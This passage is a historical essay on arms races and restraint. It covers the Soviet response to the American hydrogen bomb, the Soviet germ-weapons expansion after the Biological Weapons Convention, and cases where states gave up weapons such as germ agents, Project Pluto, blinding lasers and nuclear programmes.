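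Sakharov knew the project from the inside, and by the time he wrote he had no wish to flatter the Soviet government. But in 1949 he was a young theorist who saw little of how the leaders made decisions. Scientific American quotes him as saying that he had only recently begun to suspect that the Tube came from espionage. His claim that nothing could have dissuaded Soviet leaders is too strong, since documents show that the government had asked only for a feasibility study and then waited for months. His account of how Stalin would have interpreted American restraint is more persuasive, because the leadership took two-year-old American theory as proof of a major effort.

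McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in the New York Review of Books that the world entered the thermonuclear age through two national decisions, and that there was no evidence of Soviet hesitation. He was writing in 1982, before Goncharov's account of Beria's delay. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought it politically unrealistic, since no president could have escaped severe damage if he had renounced the bomb and the Soviets had then appeared to break through. He thought Truman chose rightly between the options in front of him, but complained that nobody had offered Truman a ban on thermonuclear tests, which Bundy considered a small step from what Fermi and Rabi had proposed. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted such a ban.

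Holloway emphasises the effect of American actions on the direction and pace of Soviet work. Fuchs's information, Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, and the Mike and Bravo tests all made the Soviet effort more urgent. This is compatible with Sakharov's view, since a government may be determined to have a weapon and still build it faster when a rival is building one too.

Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors arrested Beria that June, before the Sloika test. York thought that delaying the superbomb might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms than their predecessors. He put the chance that they would have stopped it at much less than even, but thought that chance was worth a small risk.

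### The last chance before the first test

In 1952 the State Department's Panel of Consultants on disarmament, chaired by Oppenheimer, favoured postponing the Mike test while the United States explored an agreement with Moscow that neither side would test a thermonuclear weapon. Vannevar Bush, a panel member who had overseen American military research during the war, told Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that this was the only kind of agreement he had thought possible, because any violation would be "immediately known". He also thought the test would help the Soviet programme. Bush took the case to Acheson, who would not change the plan. According to Bundy, nobody ever asked Truman to delay the test for this reason.

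The proposal came at a worse time than Fermi and Rabi's. In 1949 neither government had ordered a hydrogen bomb, but by 1952 both were close to testing one. The Soviet government had scheduled a test of the Sloika for March 1953 and would have had to cancel it. Stalin might well have refused, especially if he suspected that the Americans already knew how to make the weapon and wanted to stop him from learning.

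He would have had some reason to accept, though. A ban would have kept the Americans from proving a bomb 25 times as powerful as the Sloika, and both sides could still have had atomic bombs of several hundred kilotons. The Soviets finished developing theirs in the first half of 1953 and never tested it. Asking for a ban would have delayed the American Mike test by perhaps a few months, which would have mattered little if York is even roughly right about how much time the United States had. A refusal would have given Washington its first direct evidence on whether the Soviets were willing to hold back.

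### The weapon, its date and its form

The Soviet Union would probably have built a hydrogen bomb of some kind even if Truman had decided against an American one in January 1950. It had two groups of theorists, an original design and leaders inclined to expect the worst of the United States. American restraint alone was therefore unlikely to prevent the weapon. To that extent, the premise that the Soviets would build it anyway was probably true, though nobody in Washington had good evidence for it.

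Even so, the Soviet Union is not a clear case of an independent builder, because its leaders took up the weapon thinking the Americans were pursuing it. The Americans, in turn, gave it little attention until the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Each government seems to have acted more on what it expected of the other, with enthusiastic scientists on both sides. The weapon could still be de facto determined if neither government could change the other's mind by holding back alone, and Sakharov's account of Stalin suggests that the Americans could not. We don't know whether the two could have stopped it together, because neither ever asked the other to try.

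The timing of the hydrogen bomb was much less fixed than its eventual development. Truman's decision gave the United States a superbomb about three years earlier than in York's alternative scenarios, which was long enough for both superpowers to change leaders. The decision probably hurried the Soviets as well.

Soviet and American physicists both thought of a layered bomb and both ended with a two-stage one, which is good evidence that physics allows few designs for a bomb of unlimited power. Wellerstein and Geist stress that the two countries took different paths to the two-stage design. Either country could also have stopped before reaching it, since both had developed atomic bombs large enough to wreck a city, and the Soviets also had the Sloika, their layered bomb.

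## Why did the Soviet Union expand germ weapons after signing a ban?

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive germ-weapons programme in November 1969. Soviet leaders then approved what became the largest germ-weapons programme any country has had, and used a treaty banning such weapons as cover. This case shows what the Soviet Union did after its rival stopped. Nobody can know what Stalin would have done if the United States had given up the hydrogen bomb, because it never did.

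### Before there was a rival to match

The Soviet programme began in 1928. In his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) notes that no other country had one at the time, and that neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy. His lecture slides, published by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, list France as a possible exception.

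The new Soviet government had its own reasons to consider disease as a weapon. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that disease caused more Russian casualties than weapons did in each of the country's three major conflicts between 1904 and 1921. Russian troops had also suffered German gas attacks in the First World War. In 1925 the Red Army set up a chemical agency, whose director, Yakov Fishman, opened a small germ-warfare laboratory in Moscow. He reported in 1928 that germ weapons were feasible, and the army's governing council secretly ordered work on both weapons and defences. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet Union also joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928. The protocol banned the use of germ weapons but not their possession, and Moscow treated it as a promise not to use them first.

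Soviet leaders feared the capitalist powers in general, so rivalry may have played some part. But they were not trying to match another country's germ weapons, and in that sense the Soviet Union started its program independently.

Foreign programmes influenced Soviet work more after 1945. Soviet scientists learned from captured Japanese records and from two books by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American wartime programme. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 had appeared in American work before 1969. This copying helps explain what the Soviets worked on, but not why they expanded their programme after the Americans had closed theirs.

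### A treaty and a secret decision

Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, then changed its position in 1971. Soviet and American negotiators settled the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), dropping the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Governments signed the treaty in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain became its official custodians. When Moscow ratified the treaty, it declared that it had no germ weapons.

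According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the very end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The date is uncertain because Russia keeps the documents secret. Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme with Leitenberg, places the decision between 1969 and 1971, while NTI refers to a secret decree that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, issued in 1973. The leadership may have approved the expansion first and then used the 1973 decree to create an organisation to carry it out. If so, the Soviet Union was already planning to break the treaty when it signed, rather than deciding to do so after losing confidence in the other parties.

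The new organisation was Biopreparat, which the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* dates to 1973. It looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology organisation, and some of its work was civilian, but it answered to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff. Most employees were told that their institute did civilian work, and others that it was developing defences against germ attack. Only those with a special clearance officially knew that it was developing weapons. At Vector, an institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance, according to the CISSM slides. Others could guess. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

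Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight production plants were for mobilisation, meaning they would start large-scale production if the government expected a major war with the United States. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of the order.

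Estimates of the staff vary. NTI puts it at around 65,000, including 30,000 to 40,000 at Biopreparat, about 15,000 at the military institutes and 10,000 under the agriculture ministry. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives about 70,000, citing Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected to the United States in 1992. The Congressional Research Service reports about 60,000 for Biopreparat and four military institutes alone. The estimates share several component figures, so they may not be independent, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some American experts have challenged Alibek's claims. The estimates also include people who did civilian work, so they reflect the size of the organisation better than the number of people making weapons.

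The programme was large, but its weapons had limited reach. The Soviet military planned to deliver them by aircraft, and Leitenberg concludes that none of its systems could reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He found no evidence of the germ-carrying intercontinental missile that other accounts describe, and infers that the targets were in Europe or China. NTI, however, reports a Soviet doctrine for attacking the United States with germ weapons alongside nuclear ones. The military may have had such a doctrine without the means to carry it out, but it is odd that a programme meant to counter the Americans still could not reach them after nearly two decades.

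### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

If Soviet leaders believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick, they had the usual reason to build germ weapons, because they would have expected the United States to build them even if the Soviet Union held back. The expansion would then be a case of rivals arming because they expect each other to, although the Soviet expectation was mistaken.

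There is some evidence that Soviet officials believed the United States was still developing germ weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that Soviet authorities doubted other signatories would give up their weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that his visit was superficial. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

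The briefings are poor evidence of why the leadership decided to expand the programme. They came after the decision, and according to the CISSM slides the KGB never offered the Biopreparat scientists any proof. A government that wanted its scientists to work hard on an illegal weapon would have made the same claims whether or not they were true. Petrovsky's visit also came after the likely date of the decision, and a minister who knew about the Soviet programme had reason to look unimpressed.

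Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officials held different beliefs about whether the American programme had closed. He thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known from raw reports that it had. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals win money for their projects, and Politburo members had no easy way to check. An American military journal also published an article in 1970 about the future possibilities of germ weapons. In the Soviet Union, a similar article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet readers could easily have misunderstood it. This account is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, since nobody outside Russia has seen what the intelligence services told the Politburo about germ weapons in 1971.

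The United States may have encouraged the mistake. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and germ-weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the campaign ended by the middle of that year. It is unclear whether anyone sent the Soviets a correction.

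Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book treats the campaign as a possible influence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the campaign may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme, and that belief gave the Soviet programme impetus. The argument seems to rest mainly on plausibility and timing. The messages matched what Soviet intelligence was already inclined to think, and they arrived in the two years before the decision.

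Leitenberg testified in 2014 that the campaign did not affect the decision to violate the treaty, a conclusion he based on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior weapons scientists. According to the CISSM slides, none of his informants had heard of the campaign, and no account of the 1971 decision mentions it. The Central Committee papers he had from 1986 to 1992 never mention it either, though he acknowledged that they do not show whether it influenced Soviet policy. Soviet intelligence was never able to determine where in the United States the supposed weapons work was taking place.

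What papers written fifteen years later leave out is very weak evidence about 1971. The interviews are better evidence, but Zilinskas reports that none of the military officers and officials who ran the programme has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Leitenberg's two positions are compatible, because the messages could have strengthened a belief without changing the decision. The messages probably made little difference, since the supporters of expansion had other motives, but they could have given those supporters a useful argument. If so, American officials had concealed their country's restraint when revealing it might have reassured the Soviet Union.

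### Scientists who needed a weapon to get a laboratory

Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's. Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, a biologist who rejected modern genetics, and according to NTI, Lysenko's influence held the field back for three decades. By the late 1960s, Western scientists were making the discoveries that led to genetic engineering, and some Soviet scientists could see the gap growing.

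One of them was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented chemist who had joined the Communist Party at 28 and became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Zilinskas thinks he decided that the quickest way to get money for modern biology was to promote its military uses. He could warn the leadership that the Pentagon was likely to turn the new techniques into weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum making this case in 1970 or early 1971. Ovchinnikov reportedly modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons programme. The CISSM slides name three other scientists involved and give their motive as competition for research funds.

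According to a story that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Several scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that he had no personal interest in germ warfare and saw it as a way to gain power and hand out money. Nearly all the former weapons scientists they interviewed considered him the most influential person in winning support for the programme.

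This evidence is stronger than any we have for a sincere fear of American cheating, but it is biased. The interviewees were mostly from Biopreparat and knew Ovchinnikov or his reputation, but they were not cleared to know what the General Staff discussed, so they would naturally give the scientists much of the responsibility. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum himself and learned of its contents from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

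The Soviet fear of falling behind was therefore justified for science but not for weapons, because the Americans had stopped making germ weapons. A government worried only about the science could have paid for civilian laboratories. In 1974 the Soviet leadership did order a broad biotechnology programme for medicine, farming and industry, but Zilinskas argues that the military programme had to come first, because only the promise of weapons could persuade the Politburo to spend so much.

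The lobbying succeeded because of the Cold War. Soviet leaders were used to copying American military technology and feared being surprised by it, so Ovchinnikov's warning about American weapons persuaded them, even though it was wrong.

### What the generals wanted

Ovchinnikov's most important military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had directed the army's germ-weapons work since the 1950s. Domaradskij recalled that by the late 1960s some defence ministry officials thought Smirnov's programme was not producing useful results, and that growing Soviet nuclear strength made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have helped these critics, since the Americans had justified it partly by saying that germ weapons lacked military value.

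American restraint may therefore have come closer to encouraging Soviet restraint than the outcome suggests. According to Zilinskas, Smirnov probably responded by claiming that the Americans had merely moved their work to companies and universities. That claim is hard to disprove because any large country has thousands of laboratories that could hide weapons work. Smirnov could also point to genetic engineering to answer the complaint that the old weapons were not good enough.

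The General Staff was concerned with China as well as the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and a senior officer later recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many of the weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought China was the intended target, which would fit the short range of the delivery systems. But the reason they gave was the size of China's population, not any Chinese germ weapons. If they were right, the programme came from rivalry with China, but not from a fear that China would develop germ weapons if the Soviet Union didn't.

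Soviet leaders may also have wanted a one-sided advantage, which was possible because the Americans had stopped their own programme. The CISSM slides list this among the possible motives. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that better relations with the West were temporary, and that large military programmes would allow a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. If Soviet leaders were seeking such an advantage, they were treating the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, and no reassurance about American intentions could have changed their minds.

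That explanation would be stronger if the military had made more use of its opportunity. A secret weapon can surprise an enemy but cannot deter one. According to the CISSM slides, the defence ministry was unenthusiastic about the new programme and partly kept to its old methods. Leitenberg writes that the stockpiles still contained none of the new, genetically modified strains in 1990. Zilinskas, however, thinks that probably nobody in the General Staff opposed acquiring new weapons of this kind. Both accounts could be right if the generals were happy to accept a programme that others had proposed and that required little of them.

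The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw every Soviet weapon from the building of the factory onwards, had a clearer interest in growth. Zilinskas finds that it took little part in the original decision but became crucial to keeping the programme going. According to the slides, its links with Ovchinnikov mean it must have had a part in the decision too, but this is an inference. Few people could object, because Brezhnev left military matters to the defence ministry and very few officials knew the programme existed. The slides suggest that if the weapons had no clear target or adequate means of delivery, the programme may have been a case of arms buying out of control.

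### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union ran little risk of being caught. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Federation of American Scientists summary describes American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about the cause until a team of Western scientists visited in 1992 and traced the outbreak to the facility.

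Suspicion alone did Moscow very little harm. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes a 1984 report in which the United States publicly accused Moscow of maintaining an offensive programme and of making and using toxins. In his slides, Leitenberg rejects the best-known version of the toxin charge, the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviets had produced fungal poisons. The Americans were right about the secret programme but had weakened their own credibility. When American diplomats complained, Soviet officials accused them of harming the treaty and destroying détente.

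The low risk of punishment does not by itself explain why the Soviet Union expanded its programme, since every other member of the treaty could also have cheated with little risk, and none is known to have done so on this scale. But the risk of detection did influence Soviet behaviour later. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the destruction of its germ-weapons stockpiles because, according to the CISSM slides, talks on a chemical weapons treaty were likely to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The plan was to destroy the stockpiles, which were the most incriminating part of the programme, but keep the research and the factories.

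One premise of the argument for building dangerous technologies is that no one can check whether states are keeping an agreement to hold back. This was largely true of the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because American and Soviet negotiators had removed inspections from it.

### After the Cold War

In October 1989 Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Soviet leaders had plenty of reasons to admit the truth. The Berlin Wall fell a few weeks later, and Mikhail Gorbachev was already negotiating deep cuts in other weapons. Yet *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) made public internal papers that show officials agreeing to continue the deception. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected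 that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day.

The American and British ambassadors protested together in May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter with a selective account of the programme. Western leaders and diplomats raised the subject as many as fifteen times over the following fourteen months, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that there was an offensive programme. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the truth. Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before Zaikov's letter is unclear, but the letter gave him at least some of the details. According to the CISSM slides, Zaikov also wrote that the Americans were doing the same thing.

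Leitenberg attributes Gorbachev's failure to end the germ weapons program to political weakness. Gorbachev was losing control of Eastern Europe and parts of the Soviet Union, depended increasingly on hardliners, and received false information from his military. A general unwillingness to disarm cannot explain the failure, because he had accepted large cuts in missiles and tanks. Admitting that the program existed would also have meant admitting that the Soviet Union had been lying since 1975. This motive for secrecy grows stronger the longer the deception lasts, whatever the rival is doing.

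Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and issued a decree to end it. He promised to dismiss the officers who had run it but never did. After further defections, the United States and Britain pressed Russia into signing a joint statement in September 1992 that promised access to its facilities. Visits to non-military sites followed, but the three governments never agreed on how to visit the military ones. Russia insisted on equal rights to inspect, which the Congressional Research Service says included access to private drug companies in the West. It also wanted to settle definitions and procedures before opening its military laboratories. The process collapsed in 1996. NTI partly blames other demands on the governments' attention, and also notes that many of the old programme's managers had taken charge of Russia's germ defences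 and of the commission meant to oversee disarmament.

The budgets of the programme's civilian side collapsed after 1992, and Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Leitenberg reports that access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites gave assurance that they had turned to legitimate work. Three of the military laboratories remained closed to outsiders, although they faced the same international conditions. This suggests that an institute's fate depended more on who controlled and paid for it than on the level of threat from the West.

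Nobody outside Russia knows for certain what its military laboratories have done since. In April 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that Russia still had an offensive programme and had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It cited costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, and Russia's failure to disclose its military sites in the annual declarations that BWC members make. The United States had made the same basic accusation in 2005, according to Arms Control Today (2005). Russia now says the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes the Russian foreign ministry's complaint that the 2021 American compliance report lacked "any conclusive evidence". The public evidence proves secrecy and new building, but both could also result from a government hiding a defensive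 programme.

The latest allegations have the same weakness. In August 2026 a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said that a laboratory on an isolated Russian island might be doing research related to germ weapons, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *HUR*. Days later, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* linked a closed island facility to an institute accused of developing such weapons for the Russian military. The investigation's Russian version, Radio Svoboda's *Биологи в военной форме* ("Biologists in Uniform"), reports that the facility was built between 2021 and 2025 and is run by a military man, but it attributes the claim about weapons to Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

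The programme's survival past 1991 does not prove that rivalry had little to do with its growth, because an organisation founded out of fear can outlast that fear if its managers want to keep their institutes and secrets. Russia's relations with the West have also become hostile again, so a laboratory built in the 2020s could be a response to a new rivalry. The programme's earlier history is better evidence that rivalry played little part. The Soviet Union began it when hardly any other country had one, and expanded it about two years after its main rival had stopped. This is much closer to a state developing a weapon independently of its rivals than anything in the history of the hydrogen bomb.

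Even so, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have found it much harder to win support without the Cold War. Because their case depended on the United States looking threatening, whether or not it was building germ weapons, genuine American restraint did little to weaken it.

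## When have states gone without a dangerous weapon despite a rival?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons, even for retaliation against a germ attack. The country had been making them since the Second World War, and he asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Soviet leaders then expanded their own programme through an organisation called Biopreparat. The United States did not rebuild its germ arsenal, even after it learned of the Soviet expansion.

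### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States began to reconsider its chemical and germ weapons in April 1969, when the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected growing criticism of the programmes at home. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, links the criticism to the Vietnam War and describes how two scientists pressed for change. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that germ weapons were risky and of little use. In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, who had advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, urged Kissinger to renounce offensive germ weapons and destroy the stocks, as a panel of scientists had recommended.

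The National Security Council's staff summarised the review for a meeting on 30 October. They thought lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility", because nobody could predict or confine their effects and they would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliating with germs would also be slow, since the United States would first have to notice an attack and its own germs would then take time to infect anyone. The staff accepted that a secret germ attack could kill a large part of the American population, but did not think an American germ arsenal would help. They suggested public health measures and perhaps better warning devices instead.

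They also noted that germ weapons were fairly cheap and that virtually any industrial country could make them. Meselson argued from this that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had a lot to lose if a cheap means of mass killing became common, and that the United States was showing others how to make one through its research. The staff's summary does not include that argument, so it may have mattered less to officials than their doubts about the weapons' military value.

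After the same review, however, Nixon kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, as the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* set out. Officials agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in chemical warfare in Europe. Supporters of a chemical arsenal argued that if the Soviets used nerve gas, an American reply in kind would force Soviet troops to fight in masks and cumbersome clothing too. The Americans faced the same rival in both decisions and trusted it no more in one than in the other, so the decisions differed mainly because of what officials thought each weapon could do.

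Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons contradicts the premise that going without a weapon while a rival has it is worse than both having it. His advisers did not assume that the Soviets would hold back. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the State Department's list of the declassified papers, mentions a briefing on Soviet chemical and biological warfare by Richard Helms, the CIA director, for the National Security Council's meeting on 18 November. American intelligence was poor, and the staff wrote that no country was known to consider germ weapons important to its security. The Soviets soon proved that judgement wrong by expanding their program, but the American decision would have made sense whatever they built.

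The United States later provided even better evidence when it did not rebuild its arsenal after publicly accusing Moscow of cheating in 1984, or after Pasechnik's defection in 1989. The weapon's low value was one reason. Rebuilding would also have broken the Biological Weapons Convention, and by 1989 the Cold War was ending. But in 1984 relations were very bad, and the government still saw no need to match a weapon it believed its rival had.

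The American renunciation was not quite complete. Leitenberg dates the destruction of the stocks to 1971–72, but a 1975 Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small collection of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They came too late to explain the decision of 1971, but they could have helped keep the programme going.

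### Weapons that lost to other weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In *Death Dust*, Potter, Bidgood and colleagues report that the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq tested such weapons, Britain studied them, and Egypt may have tried to buy the materials. The researchers found no evidence that any country ever deployed one.

Radiological weapons turned out to be hard to make and store, and less useful than chemical or nuclear ones. The American version used tantalum-182, which had to be made in reactors, and the government gave priority to making plutonium for atomic bombs. Britain largely lost interest when it tested an atomic bomb in 1952.

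Rivalry with the Soviet Union had surprisingly little effect on the American radiological weapons programme. The Soviet programme began in 1947, partly out of concern about American work, and ran for about ten years, but American intelligence didn't notice it. In 1949 ignorance about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb had given the Americans a reason to hurry with their own, whereas ignorance about Soviet radiological weapons made the American radiological programme seem less urgent. One likely reason for the difference is that the hydrogen bomb had powerful American supporters. According to Kaplan's interview *Death Dust*, radiological weapons never had American supporters as senior as their Soviet ones. By 1958 those Soviet supporters had gone, and the Soviet programme faded.

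Project Pluto, an American plan for a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, got much further technically. The reactor would heat incoming air and blast it out of the back. The missile could have stayed in the air almost indefinitely, then flown to its targets at low altitude and faster than sound. According to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), the project took seven years and cost $260 million. In 1964 a reactor ran at full power for five minutes and produced 513 megawatts. The government cancelled the project on 1 July that year.

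Pluto's engine worked, but the Air Force was already deploying ballistic missiles that could do the same job. Pluto would also have deafened and irradiated people along its route to the Soviet Union, which might have crossed allied countries. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that no defence of the time could stop a ballistic missile. This made Pluto easy to give up in 1964, but the case for a missile like it could return if defences against ballistic missiles improved.

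### Missile defence and the return of Pluto

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might be able to attack without fear of retaliation, so each side had a reason to answer the other's defences with more missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each, and they cut this to one site in 1974.

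Both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted missile defences before they agreed to limit them in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, and Nixon had decided to deploy an American one called Safeguard, according to a State Department history. Safeguard survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice-president broke a tie. Because both governments had wanted these defences, the treaty is a better test of restraint between rivals than the renunciation of germ weapons, although neither side was giving up a defence that worked. An attacker could overwhelm the defences of the 1970s by adding warheads, probably for less than it cost to intercept them. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and Congress closed it within months.

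The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew the following June. He mainly wanted protection against smaller states, such as North Korea, that might acquire long-range missiles. An agreement between two rivals can thus fail because of a third country, even if neither rival has cheated.

Since then the United States has put 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to try to stop a small attack. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, later called Golden Dome, that would also defend against Russia and China. That May he said it would include interceptors in space and cost $175 billion. Russia and China condemned the plan in a joint statement the same month.

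The treaty's end also gave Russia an argument for reviving the idea behind Pluto. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal, including the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around any defence. Its development has been slow and dangerous. At least five Russian specialists died in an explosion in August 2019 that American officials blamed on an attempt to recover one of the missiles from the sea. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, but *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (Associated Press, 2023) noted that many Western experts were sceptical of the weapon. Two years later Russia's chief of general staff reported that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about fifteen hours, and Putin ordered preparations to deploy it.

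More tests may have followed. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that by 23 August both of the aircraft Russia uses to track missile flights had reached Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where it tests the weapon. An analyst told the outlet that this might mean another launch was coming.

Putin's explanation makes some sense, since Russia has less use for ordinary ballistic missiles if the United States can shoot them down. But 44 interceptors cannot stop an arsenal with well over a thousand warheads on long-range missiles, so the Burevestnik adds little to what Russia can already do. *Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses another explanation, that bureaucratic politics inside Russia may be driving the project. The two explanations are compatible, because the missile's Russian supporters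 can cite American defences to justify it. Eveleth had found what looks like the missile's deployment site, about 300 miles north of Moscow. So far the United States has not revived Pluto in response to the missile.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies could build portable lasers that would permanently blind a soldier at long range. The United States was developing such weapons, and a Chinese company put one on sale in 1995. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban, arguing that deliberate blinding was an especially cruel way to fight. The Pentagon resisted for years, then changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled its rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards. In October governments meeting in Vienna agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban came into force in 1998, and there is no confirmed case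 of an army using such a weapon since.

Moral revulsion probably mattered more in the ban on blinding lasers than in any of the other cases, but the ban also took very little away from armies. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and damage sensors, and they can still shoot enemy soldiers. Commanders also had reason to worry about their own troops, because blinding lasers were portable and might soon have been common.

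### Kennedy's forecast

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because hardly anyone doubts that they are powerful. On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four at the time, and there are nine today. However, Kennedy was warning of what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, and governments then made those efforts, so the low count is not good evidence that the danger was imaginary.

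By the usual counts, around thirty states have at least explored making nuclear weapons. Many stopped early, but others had serious programmes.

Sweden began research on nuclear weapons in the 1940s. It was neutral and near the Soviet Union, and in the 1950s its supreme commander wanted a bomb. Opposition grew inside the governing Social Democratic party, and the armed forces began to see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and tanks. Some officials expected the United States to help in a war, even without an alliance. Sweden gave up the idea in the 1960s, and in 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits its non-nuclear members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

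South Korea and Taiwan both depended on American protection, and the United States used that dependence to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. South Korea dropped its programme in the mid-1970s. Taiwan stopped in the 1970s and again in 1988, the second time after one of its nuclear scientists told the CIA about the work. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and South Korea still has none of its own. But South Korea relies on the American arsenal, so it has not quite gone without nuclear weapons.

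Argentina and Brazil had no such protector. Each had a secret programme that could have led to a bomb, though historians disagree about how far either meant to go. After military rule ended in both countries, their leaders visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect them. This is the closest real case to two states both holding back once each can see the other doing so. But their rivalry was mild, and neither expected the other to invade.

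South Africa went furthest, building six nuclear bombs and then dismantling them. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme around 1990. The Soviet Union was then in retreat, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and de Klerk was preparing to end white rule. The threat had mostly gone, so the case is weak evidence on whether states will show restraint when facing a dangerous rival.

Giving up nuclear weapons may have done Ukraine serious harm. In the 1990s it handed over the Soviet warheads left on its territory in return for assurances that its borders would be respected. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 by seizing Crimea. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine never had a usable arsenal, though it might have been able to make one. Whether or not the warheads would have protected Ukraine, other governments can now cite its experience when they argue against giving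 up a weapon.

### What did they give up?

| Weapon | Who held back | Main reasons | Has it lasted? |
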